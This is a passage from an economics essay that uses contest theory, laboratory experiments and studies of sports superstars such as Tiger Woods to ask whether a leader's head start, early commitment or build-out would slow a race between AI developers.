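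Suppose the underdog goes first and works *x* days. The favourite's best reply brings the total to √(100*x*) days, so the underdog's chance of winning is √*x*/10. That chance is worth 5√*x* days to the underdog, so its net gain is 5√*x* − *x*, which is highest when it works 6.25 days. The favourite then works 18.75 days. The underdog's chance of winning falls from a third to a quarter, but it saves almost five days of work and ends up slightly better off.

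If the favourite goes first, the same steps show that its best choice is 50 days of effort. The underdog then drops out, because it has nothing to gain by competing against that much effort for a prize worth 50 to it.

| Who goes first | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favourite's expected gain | Underdog's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
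| Underdog | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| Favourite | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Total effort is highest when the favourite commits first, even though this order discourages the underdog most. So if a laggard quits after seeing a leader's build-out, the race has not necessarily slowed. The leader may be spending more than twice what it would have spent against a rival that stayed in.

The example is extreme because the underdog values the grant only half as much as the favourite. If the values are 100 and 75, a favourite that goes first works 33.3 days and the underdog still works 16.7. Together they work 50 days, compared with 42.9 when both choose at once and 37.5 when the underdog goes first.

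Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested in a laboratory what happens when the favourite can move first. Favourites spent more than the simultaneous-move equilibrium predicts, and underdogs often chose the best reply. Total spending was significantly higher than in that equilibrium.

Whether the order of moves matters also depends on the kind of lead. In the lottery contest, it makes no difference if both sides value the prize equally and one merely has a head start. With a small head start, the two sides' totals (effort plus any head start) end up equal. At that point each side's best reply is at its peak, so a slightly different first move would hardly change the other side's effort. With a large head start, the leader is already making no effort, so the laggard cannot persuade it to do less.

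### Which order the contestants choose

Baik and Shogren asked who would go first if the contestants could decide, in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (2008; first published in 1992), a comment on Dixit's article. The economist Wolfgang Leininger asked the same question in 1993. In their models, each side announces whether it will act early or late, then makes its whole effort at that time. If both pick the same time, neither sees the other's effort before choosing its own.

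Going early is better for the underdog whatever the favourite does. If the favourite also goes early, the underdog gains 5.6 instead of nothing, and if the favourite waits, it gains 6.25 instead of 5.6. The favourite can work this out, so it waits, which gains it 56.25 instead of the 44.4 it would get by going early as well. Both sides do better than in any other order. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) summarises Leininger's result that total spending is also lower than when both choose at once.

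In the example, total effort falls by a quarter. The underdog cuts its effort by 44% and the favourite by only 16%, so the side more likely to build the most advanced system slows down less.

This result assumes that the prize stays the same however hard the two sides compete. In *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) let effort shrink the prize, as when two countries damage the territory they are fighting over. Both sides may then prefer to act at the same time, and if one goes first, it may be the favourite. Whoever goes first still commits to less effort than it would if both chose at once. An AI race is closer to this case if racing makes accidents more likely and so lowers the value of winning.

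### Going first when the highest effort wins

In the all-pay auction, the favourite gains even more by waiting. Konrad and Leininger (2005), in *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, solved the version in which some contestants act before others. If the underdog in the example goes first, it knows that the favourite will match any effort the underdog would be willing to make, so it makes none. The favourite then wins with practically no effort and gains almost the full 100, compared with 50 when both choose at once.

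If the favourite goes first, it has to work 50 days to keep the underdog out. Its gain is again 50, but it works twice as long as it does on average in the simultaneous contest.

The underdog gains nothing in any order, so it doesn't care when it acts. Konrad and Leininger point out that a small payment would get it to go early, and the favourite could afford to make it. With more than two contestants, a favourite who waits competes only against the rivals who also wait. If its rivals value the prize at 50 and 30 and only the stronger one has gone early, the favourite gains 70 instead of 50.

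A leader with a head start has less reason to go first. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100 and the leader is 50 ahead. If they choose simultaneously, the leader's effort averages 12.5 and the laggard's 37.5. A leader that commits first must put in 50 to keep the laggard out, so total effort stays at 50 but the leader now makes all of it. The best system ends 50 units beyond the leader's starting point, instead of about 21. The leader's expected gain is the same either way, but the extra effort makes it certain to win, which a government that dreads losing might well want.

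### Limits that can be lifted and spending that can't be undone

Baik, Shogren and Leininger let each side act only once. In *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, Romano and Yildirim (2005) let each side choose an effort, see the other's, and then add to its own but not reduce it.

If contestants can add to their early effort, the outcome in which the underdog goes first is no longer possible. Once the favourite has answered the underdog's 6.25 days of work with 18.75, the underdog would do best to work 11.9 days in total, so it would go back to work. A favourite that expects this has no reason to ease off. The favourite can still go first with a large effort, because it has then done more than it would later want to and cannot withdraw any of it. In the example, total effort ranges from 33.3 days, when the contestants move simultaneously, to 50, when the favourite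 goes first. Letting the contestants act early can therefore only raise total effort or leave it unchanged.

Spending on AI mostly works this way, because a developer cannot recover what it has spent on a training run but can always start another. So a leader can commit itself to racing hard just by spending, while a laggard that wants to commit itself to restraint needs something to stop it from spending more later. A domestic law that is hard to repeal might do this, as might a treaty with inspections, but a press release would not.

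If an underdog did find a way to bind itself, it could slow the race by more than the earlier example suggests. An underdog limited to 2.8 days would gain 5.6, the same as when both sides choose at once, so it could give up most of its programme without being worse off. The favourite would work 13.9 days instead of 22.2, and total effort would halve. The favourite would get nearly all the benefit, with its gain rising from 44.4 to 69.4.

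This works only if the laggard is also the underdog. A laggard that wants the prize much more than the leader does may have the better chance of winning, and a limit on its programme would then encourage the leader to do more. A favourite that holds back first also encourages its rival to do more. If the favourite limited itself to 16 days, the underdog would raise its effort from 11.1 days to 12.3.

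A leader's build-out must be hard to reverse if it is to deter a laggard. Suppose the favourite announces 50 days of work and the underdog drops out. The favourite could now win with a token effort, so it would want to cancel nearly everything it announced. An underdog that expects this should ignore the announcement and stay in. Signed contracts and finished buildings are more convincing, but chips that can train models can also serve paying customers. If the leader can switch its chips to that work as soon as the laggard gives up, the build-out commits the leader to much less racing than its size suggests.

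Early effort may also cost more, since equivalent chips usually get cheaper over time. Romano and Yildirim show that if early effort costs even slightly more, either both sides wait and then choose at the same time, or one side moves early and the other waits. In the 100-against-50 contest, the favourite gains from moving early only if early effort costs less than 12.5% more than late effort. A leader that builds far ahead of its needs is therefore paying a premium to discourage its rivals, unless it expects to use the capacity anyway.

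### What the rival can see

Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, changed Dixit's model by making the second mover pay to see what its rival did. Even a tiny cost makes going first worthless. In equilibrium, the second mover can work out what the first mover will do, so it doesn't pay to check. If it doesn't check, the first mover chooses whatever effort is best for it unobserved, and both sides end up with the same efforts as when they choose at once.

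So publishing a limit isn't enough for a laggard. If the leader trusts it and eases off to 18.75 days, the laggard does best by secretly working 11.9 days instead of 6.25. The leader can foresee this, so it will ease off only if it can check. Proving that no secret programme exists is also harder than proving that a data centre exists. Under Morgan and Várdy's assumptions, the laggard would have to make checking free for the leader, for example by opening its records and paying for the inspectors itself.

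A build-out is easier to see, but rivals can't tell from its size how much of it the owner will use for racing. Morgan and Várdy find that going first keeps its full value if rivals can easily see results, such as the distance of a long jump, rather than effort. Luck affects results, so they are worth looking at even when the rival's effort is predictable. A newly released model is a result in this sense, which suggests that a leader may discourage rivals more reliably by showing what it has built than by announcing what it will spend.

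A trivial cost of looking seems unlikely to matter so much in practice, where rivals are rarely sure of each other's plans. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the second mover choose how much to spend on observing the first mover's effort more accurately. A favourite that goes first can then keep its advantage by being unpredictable, which gives its rival a reason to look. The favourite does even better than in Dixit's model. The result covers only favourites, so it supports the leader's build-out but not the laggard's limit.

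Laboratory evidence suggests that seeing a rival's effort matters more when luck plays no part. In *Contests with revisions* (Dechenaux and Mago, 2023), one player sometimes saw the rival's effort and could then change their own. As this became more likely, average effort fell in the all-pay auction, where the highest effort wins, but did not change in the lottery contest, as the theory predicts. In both contests, players exerted more effort than the equilibrium amount.

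### More than two contestants

Early moves are more likely to speed up a race with several developers. Dixit found that if no contestant has a better than even chance of winning, any contestant that committed first would choose more effort than it would in a simultaneous contest. Half a dozen well-matched AI companies would meet this condition, and each would have a reason to announce a large build-out before the others did.

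Hinnosaar (2024), in *Optimal sequential contests*, showed that total effort rises when later contestants can see earlier efforts, and is highest when everyone can see all earlier efforts. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) notes that in the lottery contest, the order of moves makes no difference between two equal contestants, but with three or more, earlier movers spend more, win more often and earn more than later ones.

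Suppose three equal developers value the prize at 100 each. If they choose at once, each spends 22.2, or 66.7 in total. If they move one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones spent, they spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, or 78.9 in total. The first mover gains 9.6 and the last 4.5, compared with 11.1 each when they choose at once. In this case, greater openness about spending would speed up the race and leave all three worse off.

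## How an early lead changes effort in a race with several stages

The leads discussed so far either existed before anyone made an effort or came from one side committing first. In a race with several stages, the contestants create the lead through their own effort, so they also compete for it.

### Working a best-of-three race backwards

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and the first to win two rounds gets it. Each round is an all-pay auction. Konrad and Kovenock's *Multi-battle contests* (working paper 2006, journal version 2009) solves races of this kind by working backward from the end.

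If each side has won one round, the third round is an ordinary all-pay auction for the whole prize. Each side spends 50 on average and expects to gain nothing.

If one side has won the first round, the most the other can do in the second is level the score. A level score is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to make any effort. The leader can then win the second round with practically no effort and take the full prize of 100.

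The winner of the first round gets a position worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each side spends 50 on average in that round, after which the race is effectively over. Their combined effort averages 100, the same as in a single all-pay auction, but all of it comes before anyone has a lead.

After the first round, the two developers still value the prize equally and have equal costs, but winning the next round is worth 100 to the leader and 0 to the laggard. A lead gained during the race therefore discourages the laggard just as valuing the prize less would.

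Requiring more wins does not help a contestant who falls behind. In a race to ten wins between equals, the first round still decides the outcome. Extra rounds also magnify any built-in advantage. If one side values the prize at 100 and the other at 90, the favourite expects to gain 10 from a single round, 20 from a best-of-three race and 10 more for each further win required. In a race to ten wins, the underdog never competes. This is because the favourite expects to gain from a level score, so it fights back when it falls behind, which makes an early win less valuable to the underdog. If the values are 100 and 50, the underdog gives up at the start of a best-of-three race, though in a single round the two would spend 37.5 between them.

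### The fight for the first lead

Once one developer leads, it can take the later rounds as slowly as it likes. But because the developers expect this, the first round is worth the whole prize to them. They spend 100 on the first round of a best-of-three race and nothing afterwards, whereas they would spend about 33 on each round if the three were separate contests for a third of the prize each.

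Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, model a race in which two players move towards a finishing line. The eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

A race that is fierce at first and calmer once one developer leads is good for safety if only the systems built in later rounds are dangerous. But if developers cut corners early and build later systems on that hurried work, the lead comes too late to prevent the damage.

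It also matters whether the lead lasts. If an outside event, such as a leak of the leader's methods, brought the laggard level, the two would again spend 100 between them, however much they had already spent, because they can't recover that money. Konrad and Kovenock show that when the two sides value the prize almost equally, a long series of changes in the score can lead one contestant to spend several times what the prize is worth. This is unlikely in a race with several stages, and it can't happen in a single round.

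### Why the leader may work harder than the laggard

If each round is instead a lottery contest, the player who is behind keeps trying. Working backward in the same way gives the following efforts for a best-of-three race with a prize of 100.

| Score | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 (each side) | 16.4 (each side) | 32.8 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
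| 1–1 | 25 (each side) | 25 (each side) | 50 |

At 1–0, the leader gets 100 if it wins the second round. If it loses, it faces an even third round worth 25 to it, so its stake is 75. The laggard's stake is only 25, because winning takes it only to the even third round. The leader works three times as hard and wins the round three times out of four.

In a single all-pay auction where one contestant has a head start, the laggard works harder than the leader because one big effort can win the whole prize. In a race with several rounds, the same effort only evens the score, so the laggard has less reason to make it.

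The laggard cuts its effort by 71% after losing the first round, but the leader cuts its own by only 14%, so a one-round lead frees little of the leader's effort for safety work. If the laggard catches up, both sides work harder than they did at the start.

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that when progress depends partly on luck, the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. In the doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) found that effort is highest when the rivals are close together and near the finish. When a contestant wins by getting a set distance ahead, effort drops markedly once one side leads, and that side very probably wins.

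Laboratory results are only partly consistent. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random in simulated patent races and found that effort was highest when the two were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for laggards. But Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, found that leaders did not invest more than laggards who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

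### How far behind is too far

A contestant that is behind may quit even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, study two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm, but not for both if neither ever quits. The firm that started earlier, even by a day, will be the first to reach the point where carrying on pays despite the competition. The other firm would have to quit then, so it does better to quit immediately. This result holds only if the leader can make sure that it stays ahead.

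The same authors also study a race in which firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. Near the finish, the firms behave as follows.

- If they are level, both take two steps at a time.
- If the leader has one step left and the laggard two, the leader takes two steps 60% of the time, to guard against being caught. The laggard quits 76% of the time and otherwise takes two steps.
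- If the laggard is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader takes one step at a time.

The leader slows down fully only when it would notice its rival's progress before the rival could catch up. Fudenberg and colleagues show that halving the delay in noticing halves the gap at which the trailing rival gives up. For AI, this suggests that a lead should be judged against the time it takes to detect a rival's progress. A six-month lead might slow a race between developers who see each other's work every month, but not one in which a rival could work in secret for a year.

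A laggard also stays in the race if luck could put it in front. In another of their models, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the patent itself. A laggard that makes this invention first can leapfrog the leader, which may then quit. The laggard competes because it could become the favourite, and a mere chance of winning would not be enough to keep it in the race.

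### Leads that do not last

Prizes for individual rounds can also keep a laggard in the race. Suppose each round of Konrad and Kovenock's all-pay race carries a prize of 10, on top of the 100 for winning overall. When the score is level, the two sides together spend 110 on the round. When one side is a single win ahead, this falls to 5.5, and the leader wins the round about 95% of the time. With a lead of two or more, spending rises to 10 and each side wins half the rounds, because the leader can lose a round and still be ahead, so both sides compete only for the 10. An AI developer that earns money from each model it releases has a similar reason to carry on after it has fallen far behind.

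Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, asked whether equal contestants in a long enough race would spend as much on effort as the prize is worth. They assume that more effort improves a contestant's odds of winning a round but does not guarantee a win. With lottery rounds and a prize of 100, total effort averages 50 in a single round, 64.1 in a best-of-three race and 63.8 in a best-of-five, so extending the race from best-of-three to best-of-five does not increase total effort.

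Discouragement provably persists, however long the race, if the order of past wins doesn't matter, a property called exchangeability. A best-of-seven series has this property, because three wins and two losses lead to the same position in whatever order they came. In such a race, an early win never loses its value, so a lucky start keeps discouraging the contestant who is behind, and total effort stays below the value of the prize by at least a fixed share.

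The result changes if the prize goes to the first side to win a set number of rounds in a row. A single loss then wipes out the lead, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize as the required run gets longer. More generally, Deng and colleagues show that total effort comes close to the value of the prize only if dominance is almost certain to change hands. Each side must almost certainly reach a position, before the race ends, where it expects to gain almost nothing.

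One example is a market where new technology occasionally reopens the competition. The incumbent has a large advantage each time, but over enough rounds it is almost certain to lose its position, so challengers keep trying. Nokia's lead in ordinary mobile phones, for instance, counted for much less once smartphones arrived. The result is about total effort over the whole race, so effort at any given moment could still be fairly low in a long race.

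Whether an AI lead discourages rivals may therefore depend on what the next advance requires. The lead will tend to last if the advance builds on the chips, data and experience the leader already has, but even a large lead may not make the race less intense if the advance comes from a new method that lets everyone start again.

### What players did after falling behind

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) tested how a lead gained in one stage affects effort in the next. They had 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi play a two-stage all-pay auction for a prize of 20 dirhams. In each game, a player had 40 dirhams to bid across the two stages. The player with the higher total bid won, so whoever was ahead after the first stage had a head start in the second.

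Each student played 20 games against changing opponents, five under each of four rules about what players learned after the first stage: the rival's exact bid, whether it was at least 5 dirhams, whether it was at least 10, or only who was ahead. In equilibrium, total spending should equal the prize under every rule, but it was 7% to 9% higher, with no detectable difference between the rules.

In theory, second-stage bids follow the same formulas as bids in a single all-pay auction with a head start. The next table compares these predictions with averages calculated from Goel and colleagues' regression estimates, for games in which players saw exact bids and the laggard had bid nothing in the first stage. All figures are percentages of the prize.

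| Head start | Leader, predicted | Leader, estimated | Laggard, predicted | Laggard, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 44 | 50 | 42 |
| 25 | 28 | 45 | 47 | 44 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 40 | 37.5 | 39 |

Second-stage bids rose slightly as the head start grew to about a fifth of the prize, and fell only beyond that point. Laggards bid roughly what the theory predicts. Leaders hardly reduced their bids, and with a head start of half the prize they bid about three times the predicted amount.

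Laggards and leaders also differed in how a head start affected their decision to stop bidding. In theory, the chance of a zero bid in the second stage should rise by one percentage point for each point of head start. For laggards, the estimated rise was at first 0.83 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.23. For leaders it was −0.30, with a standard error of 0.20, so there is no sign that a larger lead made them more likely to stop.

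Money already spent also affected bids, though in theory it should not. For each extra dirham that both players had put in during the first stage, laggards bid about half a dirham more in the second. Goel and colleagues read this as a sign of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on because of what they have already spent.

The estimates for average bids are imprecise, and head starts and past spending together explain only 1% or 2% of the variation. Players also chose their own first-stage bids, so those who built up a large lead may simply have been keener to win. Goel and colleagues suggest assigning head starts at random to test this. AI developers also choose how hard to push early on, so those in front may be the least inclined to slow down.

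## Evidence from superstars in tournaments and from the laboratory

In professional sport, everyone can see who the favourite is, and the same players compete repeatedly, with and without the favourite. Economists have used this to look for the discouragement effect outside the laboratory, most famously with the golfer Tiger Woods. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), Woods finished 2007 with more than twice as many world-ranking points as anyone else, so the other golfers in his tournaments were clear underdogs.

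### Golfers with and without Tiger Woods

The golfer who takes the fewest strokes over four rounds wins, so a higher score is worse. Jennifer Brown, an economist then at Northwestern University, collected scores from the PGA Tour, the main American circuit, for *Quitters Never Win* (2011). She compared each golfer's scores on the same course with and without Tiger Woods playing, adjusting for the weather, the prize money and the strength of the other players.

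*Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) reprints her main estimates. The table gives the extra strokes golfers took when Woods played, with standard errors in brackets.

| Golfer's world ranking | First round | Whole tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.60 (0.28) | 1.36 (0.73) |
| 21 to 200 | 0.16 (0.11) | 0.80 (0.32) |
| Below 200 | 0.20 (0.13) | 0.60 (0.40) |

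A single stroke matters a lot at this level, since fewer than two strokes separate first and second place on average, according to *The Superstar Effect* (2012), a blog post that quotes Brown's article at length. Brown expected the best golfers to react most to Woods, because they are the ones he could keep from winning. A golfer who hopes to finish fortieth loses little when Woods plays, since the prizes for fortieth and forty-first place differ by less than $1,000.

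Woods's rivals tended to score worse in tournaments he entered, but this effect disappeared when he was out of form, as he was in 2003 and 2004, according to Sports Illustrated's *Superstar Effect* (2010). If his rivals had scored worse simply because he chose harder tournaments, the effect should have persisted through his slumps.

Brown also considered whether golfers were taking more risks. A golfer who thinks that only a brilliant round can beat Woods might attempt dangerous shots, which could worsen the average score without any fall in effort. Such risk-taking should produce more very good holes and more very bad ones, but Brown found that scores varied no more from hole to hole when Woods played, and that golfers did not attempt aggressive shots more often.

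Ranked golfers had little money to lose by playing slightly worse, so a small cut in effort is plausible. Brown calculated that an average ranked golfer who played one stroke better in every tournament with Woods would have earned only about $28,000 more over eight years. Woods gained much more from the weaker competition. His prize money for those years was $54.4 million, and it would have been $48.4 million if the ranked players had each scored one stroke better.

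Golf also pays well for second place, which gives underdogs a reason to keep trying. The winner gets 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%. Babington and colleagues describe a model by Szymanski and Valletti in which weak players facing an unbeatable star compete only for second prize. Suppose three equal players enter a lottery contest with prizes of 62.5 and 37.5, about the same ratio as in golf. A second draw between the two losers decides who gets the smaller prize. Each player puts in 16 units of effort. If one of them becomes unbeatable, the other two put in 9.4 each. With a single prize of 100, their effort would fall from 22.2 each to zero. An AI developer that could make good money from second place has a similar reason to keep trying.

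### Harder courses or less effort

Connolly and Rendleman, in *What it Takes to Win on the PGA TOUR*, found that Woods tended to enter the tournaments with the strongest fields. *Labor Supply on the PGA TOUR* (2007) explains that other leading golfers also largely choose how many tournaments they play. Those who played against Woods may therefore have been in different form from those who played in his absence.

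In Babington and colleagues' unadjusted data, top-20 golfers finished an average of 7.6 strokes under par (the standard score for the course) in tournaments without Woods and 1.6 under par in tournaments with him. Of that six-stroke gap, Brown's estimate of 1.36 remains after her adjustments. If the adjustments missed even a quarter of the difference in difficulty between the two groups of tournaments, that difference would account for the whole estimate.

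Comparing scores on the same course helps, but a course changes from year to year as organisers move the holes and rain alters the speed of the greens. The Sports Economist's *Tiger in the House* made course difficulty its main criticism of an early version of Brown's paper. Brown replied that a harder course should hurt weaker golfers at least as much as better ones, and that the weaker golfers' scores did not change significantly. But in the table above, golfers ranked below 200 were 0.6 strokes worse over the tournament when Woods played, close to the 0.8 for the group above them, and in the first round they lost slightly more than that group. The estimates for these lower-ranked golfers are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they don't show that there was no effect.

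Connolly and Rendleman challenged Brown's result in a comment published in 2014. According to Babington and colleagues, Connolly and Rendleman objected that Brown had left out some tournaments that met her own criteria and had treated the scores of golfers in the same tournament as independent. If the greens are unusually fast one week, everyone's score suffers, so a hundred scores from that week are much weaker evidence about Woods than a hundred independent ones. Brown's article had partly anticipated the second objection, reporting in a footnote that the findings were similar when she grouped the scores differently.

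Babington and colleagues then redid the analysis with the missing tournaments included, but did not adjust for television audiences, which Brown had done. Top-20 golfers were still 1.09 strokes worse over a tournament with Woods, but allowing for shared conditions raised the standard error from 0.66 to 1.13, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 stroke better to 3 strokes worse. For the first round, the estimate was 0.68 strokes worse, with a range from zero to about 1.4.

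The critics' estimates are close to Brown's. The data can't rule out that Woods made no difference over the whole tournament, but the critics did not show that the effect is absent.

A separate problem is that a worse score doesn't have to mean less effort. An earlier paper by Connolly and Rendleman, *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008), found that golfers who played alongside Woods between 1998 and 2001 took 0.46 more strokes per round than normal. They called this intimidation, and an intimidated golfer may be trying harder than usual. (Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, who used the partly random way in which the Tour pairs golfers, found no such effect.) Kellogg Insight reports that several professionals were not surprised by Brown's findings, but a few of them thought the problem was trying too hard.

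Brown argues that scores reflect effort because golfers prepare by practising, playing trial rounds and studying the course, all of which improve their scores. That is reasonable, but nobody measured the preparation.

### Other sports and programming contests

If Woods discouraged his rivals, other dominant athletes should have done the same. Babington and colleagues tested this with the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the alpine skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. Skiing seemed especially likely to show discouragement, because Vonn won 52 World Cup races in the seasons they studied, against 20 for the runner-up, and the winner of a race gets about a third of the prize money.

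They found no robust effect on the best rivals in any of these sports. With Sörenstam in the field, top-ranked women golfers were about 0.1 strokes worse in the first round and 0.6 better over the tournament, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In downhill races, top-ranked women finished about 0.9 seconds faster when Vonn competed, and top-ranked men finished about 1.3 seconds slower when Maier did.

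The skiing results provide little evidence either way. Once the analysis allows for conditions that all the skiers in a race share, the standard errors of those two downhill estimates are 3.6 and 2.1 seconds, so it could have missed an effect of several seconds in a race that lasts under two minutes.

The clearest result in skiing is that weaker competitors were more likely to finish the downhill when Maier raced, by 8 percentage points for men ranked outside the top 50 and by 5 points for men ranked 11 to 50. Babington and colleagues take this as weak evidence that a star encourages weaker athletes, perhaps because they learn from watching. But the same skiers also seem to have been about two seconds slower, though that estimate is imprecise. They may have been slower and crashed less because they had stopped taking risks.

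Babington and colleagues left out swimming and sprinting because the athletes race side by side and can react to one another. Economists have most often found encouragement in these sports, with swimmers and sprinters doing better against strong rivals. An AI race is somewhat similar, since developers see each other's releases and may work harder to match them.

The studies that Babington and colleagues cite as finding discouragement include one of Japanese golf by Tanaka and Ishino, and one of programming contests by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in which the presence of star programmers had a similar effect on less skilled ones. Programming is closer to AI development than golf is, but the programming study also found that adding contestants can raise or lower a person's effort, depending on that person's ability.

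### Lottery contests between unequal players

Laboratory experiments can separate effort from ability, because the experimenter decides how much each player's effort counts. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, had 192 people, mostly students, play 30 rounds of a lottery contest in Munich. In each round, a player met a randomly chosen opponent, received 600 points and could spend any number of them on lottery tickets. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, or €10, in the last 10. In half of the sessions, every player got one ticket per point. In the other half, one player in each pair got two tickets per point, and both players knew it.

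In theory, both players should spend 11% less when one is twice as strong. The table compares this prediction with what players did in the later rounds for each prize, after some practice.

| Player | Prize 200, predicted | Prize 200, actual | Prize 1,000, predicted | Prize 1,000, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing an equal | 50 | 60 | 250 | 260 |
| Weaker player | 44 | 54 | 222 | 191 |
| Stronger player | 44 | 59 | 222 | 259 |

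With the larger prize, weaker players spent 27% less than players who faced an equal, while stronger players spent the same. Total spending fell by about 14%, nearly all of it because weaker players spent less. With the smaller prize, the differences were in the same direction but much smaller.

The experiment shows clearly that weaker players were discouraged, but the evidence that favourites didn't ease off is weaker. With the larger prize, weaker players spent 69 points less than evenly matched players, with a standard error of 12. Stronger players spent about 1 point less, with a standard error of 22. The predicted fall of 28 points is within that margin of error, so the experiment can't rule out that favourites eased off as predicted.

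The weaker players also spent more over time, averaging 155 points in the first three rounds with the larger prize and 230 in the last three. By then they were spending only 10% less than evenly matched players. They may have learned that giving up was a mistake. But March and Sahm had first given the weaker role to the more cautious half of the players and then switched the roles, so part of the increase may come from bolder players taking over that role.

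### Why a favourite might not ease off

March and Sahm explain their result by disappointment aversion, which means that getting less than expected hurts more than getting more than expected pleases. A player who expects to win is therefore more disappointed by losing. In their model, this makes the favourite behave as if the prize were larger.

Suppose the prize is 100, and each unit by which a contestant falls short of its expectations hurts as much as losing one more unit. Two equal contestants who each expect an even chance of winning then compete as if the prize were worth 150, and each put in 37.5. Now suppose one contestant's effort counts double. If this favourite feels sure of winning and the underdog expects to win one time in three, they compete as if the prize were worth 200 to the favourite and 133 to the underdog. The favourite still puts in 37.5, and the underdog cuts back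 to 25.

The favourite in this example wins only three times out of four, so it has overrated its chances. If both contestants judged their chances correctly, the favourite would put in 34, which is 9% less than against an equal. Disappointment aversion alone explains why underdogs cut their effort more than favourites do, but the favourite must also be overconfident if it is not to ease off at all. An AI developer whose investors and staff already count on winning could well be overconfident in this way.

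Developers are also organisations, and groups may respond to inequality differently from individuals. Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2018), in *Not all Group Members are created Equal*, ran lottery contests between groups of three. Some groups had three members of medium ability, and others had one low, one medium and one high. Contests involving a mixed group produced more effort than contests between two uniform groups. Effort was highest when a mixed group met a uniform one, although theory predicts that effort falls in that case.

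Part of the reason is that people did not behave as selfish players would. In theory, only the most able member of a mixed group should make any effort, but all three members contributed almost equally. Average ability was the same in every group, so neither side was clearly weaker. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unequal groups can compete hard than that a group well behind would keep trying.

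### How much favourites relax

The superstar studies can't show whether the favourite relaxes. Brown, and Babington and colleagues, left out the stars' own scores, and Woods has no scores from tournaments he missed to serve as a comparison.

Woods had room to ease off. Connolly and Rendleman estimated that he could have finished fourth or better in every tournament he entered in 2000 just by playing "average" golf. In the tournaments he won, he took 0.71 fewer strokes per round than other winners did, which might suggest that he kept pushing. But he chose tournaments with strong fields, where winning takes a lower score.

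Other evidence on favourites comes mostly from small experiments, which March and Sahm review. Anderson and Freeborn found no significant difference in effort between players facing an equal and players twice as strong as their opponents. Rockenbach and Waligora found that stronger players spent about the same when their advantage was two to one, while weaker players spent much less. Fonseca found that both sides cut back at a ratio of about 2.3 to one, but the prize was only 20 pence. March and Sahm add that studies of professional tennis by Sunde and amateur golf by Franke also found that discouragement mainly affects the weaker side.

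At a ratio of two to one, the predicted cut in spending is 11%, which is hard to detect because spending varies so widely among players. At four to one the predicted cut is 36%, and Rockenbach and Waligora found that both sides did spend less. Favourites may therefore relax when they are far enough ahead. In the two-stage experiment by Goel and colleagues, however, leaders hardly reduced their bids even with a head start of half the prize.

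The argument that a large lead is good for safety depends on the leader slowing down. Discouraged laggards help only indirectly, by making it less risky for the leader to do so. The evidence that underdogs reduce their effort is uneven but fairly good, at least in the laboratory. There is much less evidence that favourites then do the same, and it suggests that they do so only when the gap is very large.

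A favourite that gets more out of each unit of effort can spend less and still advance faster. In March and Sahm's experiment, however, stronger players spent as many points as equally matched players did and got twice as many tickets for them.

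## Loser penalties, existential stakes and gambling by the laggard

In most of the contests described so far, the loser has only wasted its effort. The loser of an AI race may expect something much worse, such as a permanent loss of power to its rival. This prospect makes both sides race harder and usually makes a lead less discouraging to the laggard. It can also push the laggard into gambles that a leader would avoid.

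### A loss counts like a larger prize

If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −100, the stake is 200, so a contestant competes as it would for a prize of 200 with no penalty for losing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2009), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, solved the all-pay auction between two equal contestants with such a penalty. Each picks its effort at random, with every level between 0 and the sum of the prize and the penalty equally likely. In this example, each exerts an average effort of 100 and expects to end up 100 worse off, the same as if it had lost without trying.

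Suppose the losing grant-writing team must also close a laboratory, a loss equivalent to 100 days of work. The stakes rise from 100 to 200 days for the favourite and from 50 to 150 for the underdog. The favourite's average effort rises from 25 days to 75, and the underdog's from 12.5 to 56.25. The underdog now stays out a quarter of the time instead of half, and the favourite's chance of winning drops from 75% to 62.5%.

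The favourite ends up 100 days worse off on average, although it loses only three times in eight. Of those days, 37.5 come from the risk of losing the laboratory, 50 from the extra work, and 12.5 from the lower chance of getting the grant.

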